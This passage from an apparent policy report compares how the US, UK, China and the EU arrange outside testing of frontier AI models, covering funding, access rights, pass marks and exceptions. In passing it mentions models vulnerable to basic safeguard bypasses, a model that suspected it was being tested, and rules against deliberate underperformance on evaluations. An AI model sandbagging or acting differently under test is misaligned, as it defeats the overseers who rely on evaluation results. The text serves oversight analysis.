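There is no good count of qualified evaluators, but the available evidence suggests that there are few. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the documents that companies publish about new models, and traced 519 evaluations to the organisations behind them. The companies ran 68 per cent of these themselves. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supplied much of the money. The study could trace only what evaluators and funders disclosed, so there may be other ties.

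Outside testing organisations can be tiny. Harmony Intelligence, a private company that specialises in testing for catastrophic risks, had four research engineers when its chief executive described its first year in a talk, *Third-Party Evals*. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the team that built the model, which is far more than a company of that size could provide. The Frontier Model Forum also reports that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Its members have an interest in saying so, but the other evidence supports the claim.

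A shortage of evaluators makes strict independence rules harder to apply. If a regulator barred everyone who had recently worked for a developer, received its money or evaluated its previous model, there might be nobody left who could do the job. A central fund would help because it could pay for training new evaluators as well as for the evaluations.

Governments can also employ evaluators directly. The UK has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. A public institute doesn't depend on developers for its budget, but it needs their permission to test a model before release unless the law gives it a right of access.

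## Voluntary testing commitments in the US, the UK and the G7

While the EU was negotiating the AI Act in the second half of 2023, the US, the UK and the G7 group of rich democracies tried to get outside testing without passing laws. They published four documents on the subject between July and November. None gave an outside evaluator the right to test a model, although one, a US presidential order, required companies to report certain test results.

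### Four documents on outside testing

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with President Joe Biden's administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the first as a commitment to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Each company would develop a detailed testing programme, "including drawing on independent domain experts", for every major release the commitments covered. The programme would give significant attention to weapons, cyberattacks, tool use and self-replication by models, and bias.

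This is firmer than the European Parliament's clause of a month earlier, because the companies promised to use outside testers, which the clause mentioned only as an example of how to comply. But the companies could choose the experts, and the document neither defines independence nor names a test. It calls model evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry". PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report, pointed out that the commitments didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

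The July text covers only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among its examples. A company could therefore have released a model as capable as GPT-4 without showing it to any outsider. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Neither version gives a way to tell which of two models is more powerful.

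Biden went further on 30 October with *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring developers of the most powerful models to report the models' results in red-teaming based on NIST guidance, which NIST had 270 days to write. Until that guidance was ready, a company had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" in certain areas, such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

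On a plain reading, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. The order didn't require outside testers either. NIST was to write its guidance for developers, who could have their own staff run the tests.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released openly in July 2024, is above the AI Act's threshold but fell well short of the US one. A developer can't recall a model after releasing it openly, so the US threshold was arguably too high.

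Also on 30 October, the G7 governments issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It calls for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", particularly before release, whereas recital 114 of the AI Act lets a provider choose between internal and external testing. The code is voluntary guidance, and the governments promised only to develop proposals for monitoring it. It gives red-teaming as an example of a testing method and encourages developers to use international standards in designing tests, though in 2023 there were none for evaluating foundation models.

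The last document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), came out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. On 2 November ten countries, the EU and a group of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral endorsed a plan to collaborate on testing. In the document, governments recognise "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" before and after release, within their own legal frameworks. In a press release, the UK government described this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe. This overstated the change, because the companies still controlled access to the models.

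| Document | Who tests? | Can anyone insist? | What measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | The company and outsiders, including independent experts | No | None named |
| Executive Order 14110 | The company, or testers it chooses | The government can demand results, but not an outside test | NIST guidance, due in July 2024 |
| G7 code | The company and independent outsiders | No | A combination of methods, such as red-teaming |
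| Bletchley statement | Companies, with governments seeing that outside tests happen | Only if national law allows it | Shared methods and standards, "in due course" |

### A state evaluator without legal powers

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute's first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

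The Institute was a new kind of evaluator. Its technical staff could run the tests themselves, but unlike the authorities that approve new cars, it couldn't stop a release. It also couldn't require developers to show it a model, because the government had set it up inside a ministry without a law granting it that power.

In February 2024 the Institute described four main methods: automated tests of ability, red-teaming by experts, tests of AI agents, and studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful compared with ordinary internet searches. It also said that it was not a regulator, that its evaluations were not comprehensive, and that it did not aim to declare any system safe. In May it published results for five models and reported that all were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get around their safeguards. It did not name the models, which may have made companies more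 willing to cooperate, but meant that customers couldn't tell which products were vulnerable.

Access to models before release was harder to get. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the Institute anything close to it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. At Bletchley the companies had only recognised the importance of collaborating on tests, so it was hard to accuse any of them of breaking a promise. The Bletchley statement doesn't specify which version of a model a company should share, for how long, or how many weeks before release.

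Vice President Kamala Harris had announced a US institute in a speech on 1 November 2023, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*. The institute became part of NIST, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that allowed it to test their models directly. Later that year the US and UK institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, so voluntary access did eventually work, at least with these two companies.

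### Did the companies keep their promises?

The most thorough check on the White House commitments is the study by Wang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the Stanford study of the draft AI Act. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company conducted external red-teaming. They scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. Companies earned a point for each indicator they had met, according to their own public documents up to the end of 2024.

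Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 per cent. With only two possible scores, they would have agreed on about half by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.5, compared with 0.74 in the Stanford study. The whole team then settled the disagreements and identified the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a main cause. Even a company that wanted to comply might therefore not have known what to do.

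The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3, followed by Anthropic with 80.0 and Google with 76.7, and Apple was last with 13.3. Several of the results bear directly on outside scrutiny:

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 companies |
| Red-team for all the listed risks | 2 of 16 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
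| Reward outsiders who report faults | Average score 34.4% |
| Protect model weights from theft | Average score 17% |

(The paper also gives 22.9 per cent for the last of these, but that is impossible if, as it reports, 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

The overall average probably overstates how well the companies did. Four of the 30 points were for labelling AI-generated audio and images, and many companies got them automatically because they made no models that generate audio or images. That alone could add 13 percentage points to a company's score.

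In other ways the study may be too harsh. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, so a company could have met the other seven privately and still scored badly. Companies also have good reason not to describe exactly how they protect their model weights. More importantly for policy, the study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0 per cent, while the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

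MIT Technology Review published a review a year after the first commitments, and six of the seven original signatories answered its questions. The review found evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and public reporting.

### After the order

Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. Unlike the order, the companies' commitments had no legal force, but nobody cancelled them.

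In June 2025 the Department of Commerce turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include making "voluntary agreements" with developers and evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but lists no power to demand access to a model. CAISSI can still examine open models without permission, and in 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

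CAISI's other tasks could conflict with independent evaluation. It is the industry's main point of contact in government, and it has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. It may therefore be reluctant to publish results that a foreign regulator could use against an American company.

CAISSI has also drawn on private companies for its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry work that could be either useful or dangerous, which Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best answered about 67 per cent correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale kept the questions private so that developers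 couldn't train on them. But Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025, and a legal test of independence would normally examine such a tie.

In 2026 the Trump administration became more interested in testing. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that officials were alarmed when Anthropic announced in April that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws. An order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that the order also called for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure cyber abilities. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, and industry leaders had reportedly wanted 14, according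 to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*. The order expressly doesn't authorise "mandatory governmental licensing".

The White House finalised the details of its voluntary AI testing framework in August but didn't disclose the document, the metrics or the start date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It had still not released the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but secrecy about the scheme's rules is harder to justify, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has taken part properly without knowing the rules.

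Later that month six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which includes independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House called it morally binding. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

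The UK also continues to rely on pledges. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles on responsible development (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Companies still share unreleased models with the AI Security Institute, including the version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that often considered that it might be in a test.

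### Speed against choice

The best argument for voluntary testing is its speed. The UK launched its institute in November 2023, while the AI Act's duty to evaluate the most capable models didn't apply until August 2025. In those 21 months the Institute hired specialists, built tests and tried them on models, including some not yet public. It could also drop tests as soon as they stopped being useful. Lawmakers in 2023 would have had few good methods to specify, and companies might have given inspectors only what the law required.

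A lack of settled testing methods doesn't justify letting companies decide whether their models are examined. The UK could have given its institute a right to examine models before release while the staff worked out the tests. Without that right, a government learns most about the companies that cooperate, and a developer with something to hide can decline.

The White House described the 2023 commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations replaced them. In 2026, six companies agreed to hire auditors. Five of them had already promised external red-teaming in 2023, and the sixth, Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX), had not signed those commitments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting what AI produces on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable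 evidence, and the same objection applies to a promise of testing that nobody outside can check. Voluntary access was a reasonable way to start when almost no government had staff who could test a model, but it is much harder to defend now that the UK and the US both have such staff.

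## China's pass marks for generative AI services

China requires a safety assessment for most public chatbots and sets pass marks for it. For example, at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The provider may write the questions and grade the answers itself, although officials also run their own tests.

### From the Interim Measures to TC260-003

The legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued on 10 July 2023 by seven government agencies led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The Measures took effect on 15 August and were China's first binding rules on generative AI, according to Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. They prohibit content contrary to "core socialist values", as Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating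 General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* notes.

Providers must file a service with the CAC if it could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most chatbots open to the public. Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment of these services. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published a document setting out the assessment method. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as a clear standard for the assessment.

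On 11 October 2023, TC260 published a draft of its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* for feedback. The final version, numbered TC260-003, is dated 29 February 2024. Its preface lists the organisations and people who drafted it. They include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, whose products the rules cover, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Outsiders can't get such a list for the EU's committee.

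### The test as written

TC260-003 has seven numerical checks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, judged by keywords | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, judged by a classifier | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
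| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by keywords, classifiers and similar tools | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

An answer or a piece of training data is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The assessor draws the questions at random from three banks that the provider builds. One bank has 2,000 questions for testing answers, and the other two have 500 each for testing refusals. The final version kept the October draft's pass marks but made the 2,000-question minimum a recommendation.

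A chatbot that declined every question would produce almost no unacceptable content and would refuse everything it should, but it would fail the fifth check, which limits how often a model can refuse harmless questions. The bank of questions the model should answer has to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as health and gender, so a provider can't block every mention of politics. But the provider decides which political questions go in which bank. It can put a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre among those the model should refuse, and one about the founding of the People's Republic among those it should answer.

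The training-data checks are looser than they look, because a provider training on a billion documents could meet the 98 per cent mark even if 20 million of them contained a listed risk. However, another clause requires providers to filter out all "illegal and unhealthy" information. Providers also may not use any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is of this kind.

### How often luck decides

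With 1,000 questions and a true rate of 90 per cent, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 89 per cent of all the questions of this kind that anyone might ask. It should fail. On 1,000 questions it will give 890 acceptable answers on average, and it needs 900 to pass. The typical variation between samples is:

√(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11) ≈ 9.9 answers

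The model therefore needs a sample about one standard deviation easier than average, which happens about 17 per cent of the time. The same calculation for other models gives:

| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing all three, if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 53% | 15% |
| 91% | 88% | 67% |
| 92% | 99% | 97% |

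Requiring three passes makes it much harder for a bad model to pass by luck, but a model with a true rate of 91 per cent, which should pass, would fail a third of the time. The real chances lie between the two columns, because three samples of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 must share questions. The refusal checks are less precise because they use only 300 questions. A model that refuses 94 per cent of what it should refuse has about a 28 per cent chance of reaching 95 per cent.

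TC260-003 also sets no limit on retakes. The 89 per cent model would have a better than even chance of passing a single check at least once in four attempts, each with a fresh sample.

Grading errors can affect a model's score more than chance does. TC260-003 sets no minimum accuracy for the classifier. Suppose 12 per cent of a model's answers are unacceptable, and the classifier catches four-fifths of them without raising any false alarms. It will flag 9.6 per cent of the answers, so the model will score 90.4 per cent and pass, although only 88 per cent of its answers are acceptable.

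### What the questions measure

The 31 risks fall into five groups, and the document recommends a minimum number of questions for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Questions per risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values, such as inciting subversion, harming the image of the state, or promoting terrorism or pornography | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age | 9 | 50 | 450 |
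| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider can choose the other 870 in a bank of 2,000 and could pick ones its model handles well. The risks also have no separate pass marks. A model could fail all 50 questions on each of four risks, including promoting terrorism, and still score 90 per cent on the whole bank if it answered everything else acceptably.

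Much of this is political. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the later national standard, notes that the required keyword library concentrates on the first two groups. The political emphasis may be stronger in practice. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that companies had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. It also reported that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the published minimum (quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*).

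A precise threshold doesn't make the measure valid. Two graders could reasonably disagree about whether a paragraph on a past famine "harms the image of the state". The score also doesn't measure truthfulness. An accurate account of the 1989 massacre could count as unacceptable, while a refusal or a vague official phrase would not, so on such questions a higher score may mean a less informative chatbot.

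*China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a study in which Chinese models were more likely than others to refuse political questions or answer them inaccurately. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain all of it. The comparison can't prove that the rules caused the gap, but one would expect such a gap from a test that rewards this behaviour.

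TC260-003 sets no pass mark for the dangers that worried the White House and the UK in 2023. A general clause requires providers to pay close attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. None of the seven checks covers these abilities, although the banks may include questions about them.

### Who runs the test

A provider may assess its own service or hire an outside agency. The document doesn't define what makes an agency independent or competent. If the provider does the assessment, three senior people must sign the report: its legal representative, the person responsible for the overall assessment, and the person responsible for the legal part. Their signatures make it harder for managers to blame a junior engineer later, but all three have an interest in seeing the service launch.

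The provider marks each clause "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and submits the report when it files. Missing a pass mark doesn't automatically block the service, but the provider has to explain why it fell short and either prove that another measure is just as safe or describe how it will meet the requirement. If it fails some clauses, the report's overall conclusion is that it "partially" meets the requirements. The document doesn't specify whether the authorities must reject such a filing, which leaves the decision to their discretion.

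Besides using the report, officials were testing models themselves with large sets of questions, according to a Financial Times investigation of July 2024. Davies (2024), in *Communist AI?*, and Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* both relay the investigation. ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI were among the companies that had to take part. An employee of a company in Hangzhou described a CAC team working in its conference room. The company failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked other companies what might have gone wrong, and passed on its second attempt. The process took months.

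In this second stage, an evaluator with no commercial tie to the company can insist on testing the model, which was not possible under any of the voluntary schemes. But that evaluator, the CAC, is also the country's internet censor. It is independent of the provider but not of the state, and part of what it tests is how the model portrays the state. Its questions and grading rules aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether it treats companies equally.

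TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a later Wall Street Journal report, describes agencies that train companies' chatbots to get through the process. This training may make a model safer in ordinary use, or it may only improve its answers to the expected questions.

### The 2025 national standard

In April 2025 China turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November. The "T" marks it as recommended, but according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, such a standard becomes binding in practice when regulators refer to it in enforcement. DeepSeek joined the list of drafters.

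All the pass marks in Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) are the same as before. The main changes are in how the test works:

- The 90 per cent mark for answers is now a requirement in the main text, while the refusal marks, the training-data marks and the sample sizes are in an appendix "for reference".
- There are two checks of the answers instead of three, one by people and one by technical means such as keywords and classifiers.
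- The question banks must cover every language the service supports and every kind of content it produces, including images, audio and video.

With two independent checks, the 89 per cent model's chance of passing both rises from 0.5 to about 3 per cent, which is still small. The wider coverage is an improvement, because a model that refuses a request in Chinese may comply in English. But the total is still only 2,000 questions, so a service with four kinds of content and ten languages could average 50 questions per combination, or fewer than two per risk.

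### What a fixed number is good for

The best argument for China's approach is speed. TC260 finished a document with pass marks less than eight months after the agencies issued the Interim Measures. The EU took more than three years to get from the Commission's request to its first harmonised standard, which has no pass marks. Zhang Linghan, a law professor and one of the named drafters of TC260-003, argues that small, fast and targeted rules let governance keep pace with technology and leave room for innovation. The 2025 revision supports part of this claim, since it added languages and media without a new law.

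Published numbers also give a company a target before it spends money on a launch, and make it possible to process many services. By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on recent filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total at the end of 2025 was 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Providers completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, about two a day. Another 955 applications that use an already filed model had completed a simpler registration with local authorities.

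However, the Hangzhou company's experience suggests that a provider can meet the published marks and still not know whether it will pass. The marks do even less to make results comparable. TC260 set them but let each provider write its own questions, so 93 per cent at one company may be a worse result than 91 per cent at another. The public can't compare the scores anyway, because the Cyberspace Administration of China announces which services have completed filing but not how they scored.

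Enforcement depends more on filing and on content than on the scores. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) notes that the CAC can take down public services that haven't filed. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some officials fear too much regulation will hold Chinese AI back.

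CAICT, a state-linked research institute, also runs a voluntary testing scheme that looks more like the work of the UK's institute. It invites companies to register their models for safety tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes CAICT's July 2025 results on the safety of code from 15 models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". It has also reported that one Chinese model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 per cent when testers tried to manipulate it. TC260's question banks don't have to include attacks of this kind. But CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, and ChinAI notes that China's rules for the most advanced models don't require regular red-teaming.

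## The EU Code of Practice and the Commission's power to evaluate models

For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU has detailed rules on who may evaluate a model and how much they may see, but no set test or minimum score, whereas China sets pass marks and lets the provider run the test. The EU's rules for evaluators that a provider brings in are in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, and its rules for evaluators that the Commission appoints are in a binding regulation from July 2026.

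### What a provider promises by signing the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, mentions them explicitly. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the code. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk.

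A provider that signs the Code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. Under the Code's terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it calls it a "presumption of conformity".

An appendix in the Code requires a signatory to test its model itself and also have qualified, independent outsiders test it for each systemic risk. These risks always include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

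| | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Independence | No financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, and freedom from its control in reaching conclusions |
| Qualifications | Expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models, secure handling of information, and agreement to protect trade secrets |
| Access | As appropriate, the model's internal activity, gradients, raw outputs and written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
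| Information | As appropriate, the model's specifications, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results |
| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days is appropriate for most |
| Resources | Adequate computing power, staff and engineering support |

This is much more than GPT-4's outside testers had. But the words "as appropriate" leave the provider some room to argue that a particular evaluator doesn't need, say, the gradients.

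The Code also requires test results to be accurate, reproducible and a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Evaluators must try to draw out as much of the model's capability as a realistic attacker could, and reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. The provider may not store or analyse outside evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which should make it harder to train the next model on the test.

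After releasing a model, a signatory has to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to it. The signatory also promises not to retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules of conduct. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, although the provider still decides which evaluators to admit.

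The Code's definition of independence is weaker than it looks, because the provider chooses its evaluators and may pay them, and the Code does not limit how much of an evaluator's income can come from one company. At a workshop in July 2026, the AI Office presented a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations, who suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which introduces the October report on the workshop, cautions that the Office's views may change. If the Office adopts such a system, it could use published criteria to reject a provider's choice of a friendly or unqualified evaluator.

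### Two exceptions

A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two cases: when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or when the signatory has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

The first exception has three conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially add to the risk. And there must be no known difference between the models, for example in their design or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

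The comparison is separate for each risk. Suppose a company releases a model that is much better at programming than its predecessor but no better at biology. It would need outsiders to test the new model for cyberattack risk, but might be able to skip the outside test for biological weapons risk.

The benchmarks for this comparison can be "light-weight", and a small test can easily miss a real difference. Suppose the reference model would answer 60 per cent of an unlimited supply of questions correctly, and the new model 65 per cent. If each answers 100 separately drawn questions, the new model will score no higher than the reference model about one time in four. With 1,000 questions each, that falls to about one time in a hundred. The Code calls for a wide safety margin for measurement error but leaves providers to decide how wide.

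Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the first exception as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". "Proven" is too strong, because the provider makes the comparison itself and outsiders need not have tested the reference model. Any model on the market before the chapter's publication can serve as the reference model if the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

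For the second exception, the provider must start looking for independent evaluators early, such as through a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the provider may go ahead with its own tests, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### Do the exceptions hollow out the duty?

The drafters had earlier planned a somewhat broader role for outsiders. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, including one entirely about outside assessors. They would have assessed systemic risks more generally, including through model evaluation. The final Code has ten such commitments, and the outsiders' task before release is to evaluate the model. The March draft had no key performance indicators, and the drafters warned readers not to expect any in the final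 version.

During the last round of drafting, interface, a European technology policy think tank, wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. It argued that a firm rule would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they needed to enter the market. The final Code includes the four-week search only as an example and keeps the exception for similarly safe models.

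Supporters say the Code adds to the Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the requirement for outside evaluation as a response to longstanding concerns about the companies, and notes that several of them had not yet published a safety framework.

The first exception seems mostly reasonable. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, calls it "pretty broad ranging" and gives the example of a company that trains three models at once, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company has shown that Opus, the most capable, is safe, and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, a second full examination would take up scarce evaluators' time for little benefit. The exception shouldn't cover models that are clearly more capable than every earlier one at something dangerous, which are the models that most need outside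 testing. Companies probably can't stretch the exception by comparing each new model with the last exempt one, because a model that skipped part of the full assessment doesn't qualify as a reference.

The second exception is easier to abuse. A company could advertise for evaluators but offer a low fee, a short deadline and a strict confidentiality agreement, then report that nobody suitable had accepted. It would have to justify the missing evaluation in its report to the AI Office, which could ask for the terms. But the public might never find out, because a signatory has to publish only a summary of that report, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A public list of qualified evaluators would make it much harder to claim that none were available.

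By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers had signed. Companies that refuse must still comply with Article 55, but the Code's duty to involve outside evaluators doesn't bind them, and they can try to persuade the AI Office that their own tests are good enough.

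### Article 92 and the scientific panel

Signatories to the Code of Practice invite their evaluators, but *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the Commission examine a model without an invitation. Its AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information the provider has supplied is insufficient. It may also evaluate one to investigate systemic risks across the EU, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel.

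The panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. This lets people outside the companies and the Commission start an inquiry, although the Office decides whether to evaluate the model.

A compliance case would normally go like this:

1. The AI Office asks the provider for documents and other information.
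2. If it wishes, the Office holds a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.
3. If the information is insufficient, the Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission requests access to the model. The request must give its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for refusing.
4. The Office's staff, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints, evaluate the model.
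5. The Commission decides what to do about the result.

As a last step under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. The voluntary schemes in the US and the UK do not give governments these powers.

### As much access as an employee

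Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the interfaces that let one program send requests to another, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider could have disputed what that covered. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, removes most of the doubt. The Commission may request access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may also inspect and change the state of the system while using it. Access can include every level the provider gives its own employees, if this is appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.

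The provider must also ensure that technical limits don't seriously impede the work. For example, the Commission can set minimum speeds so that a provider can't formally grant access but limit it to ten questions an hour.

The provider may have to turn off any logging that would record what the Commission does with the model. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions as they arrived and change the model or its filters before the evaluation ended. Because providers also use logs to detect theft and misuse, the regulation allows logging to be turned off only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation.

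In METR's investigation at OpenAI, the company controlled what the investigators could see. An evaluator appointed by the Commission could have a legal right to access a company's records, models and systems, although it still couldn't examine a model the company had already deleted.

### Who counts as independent

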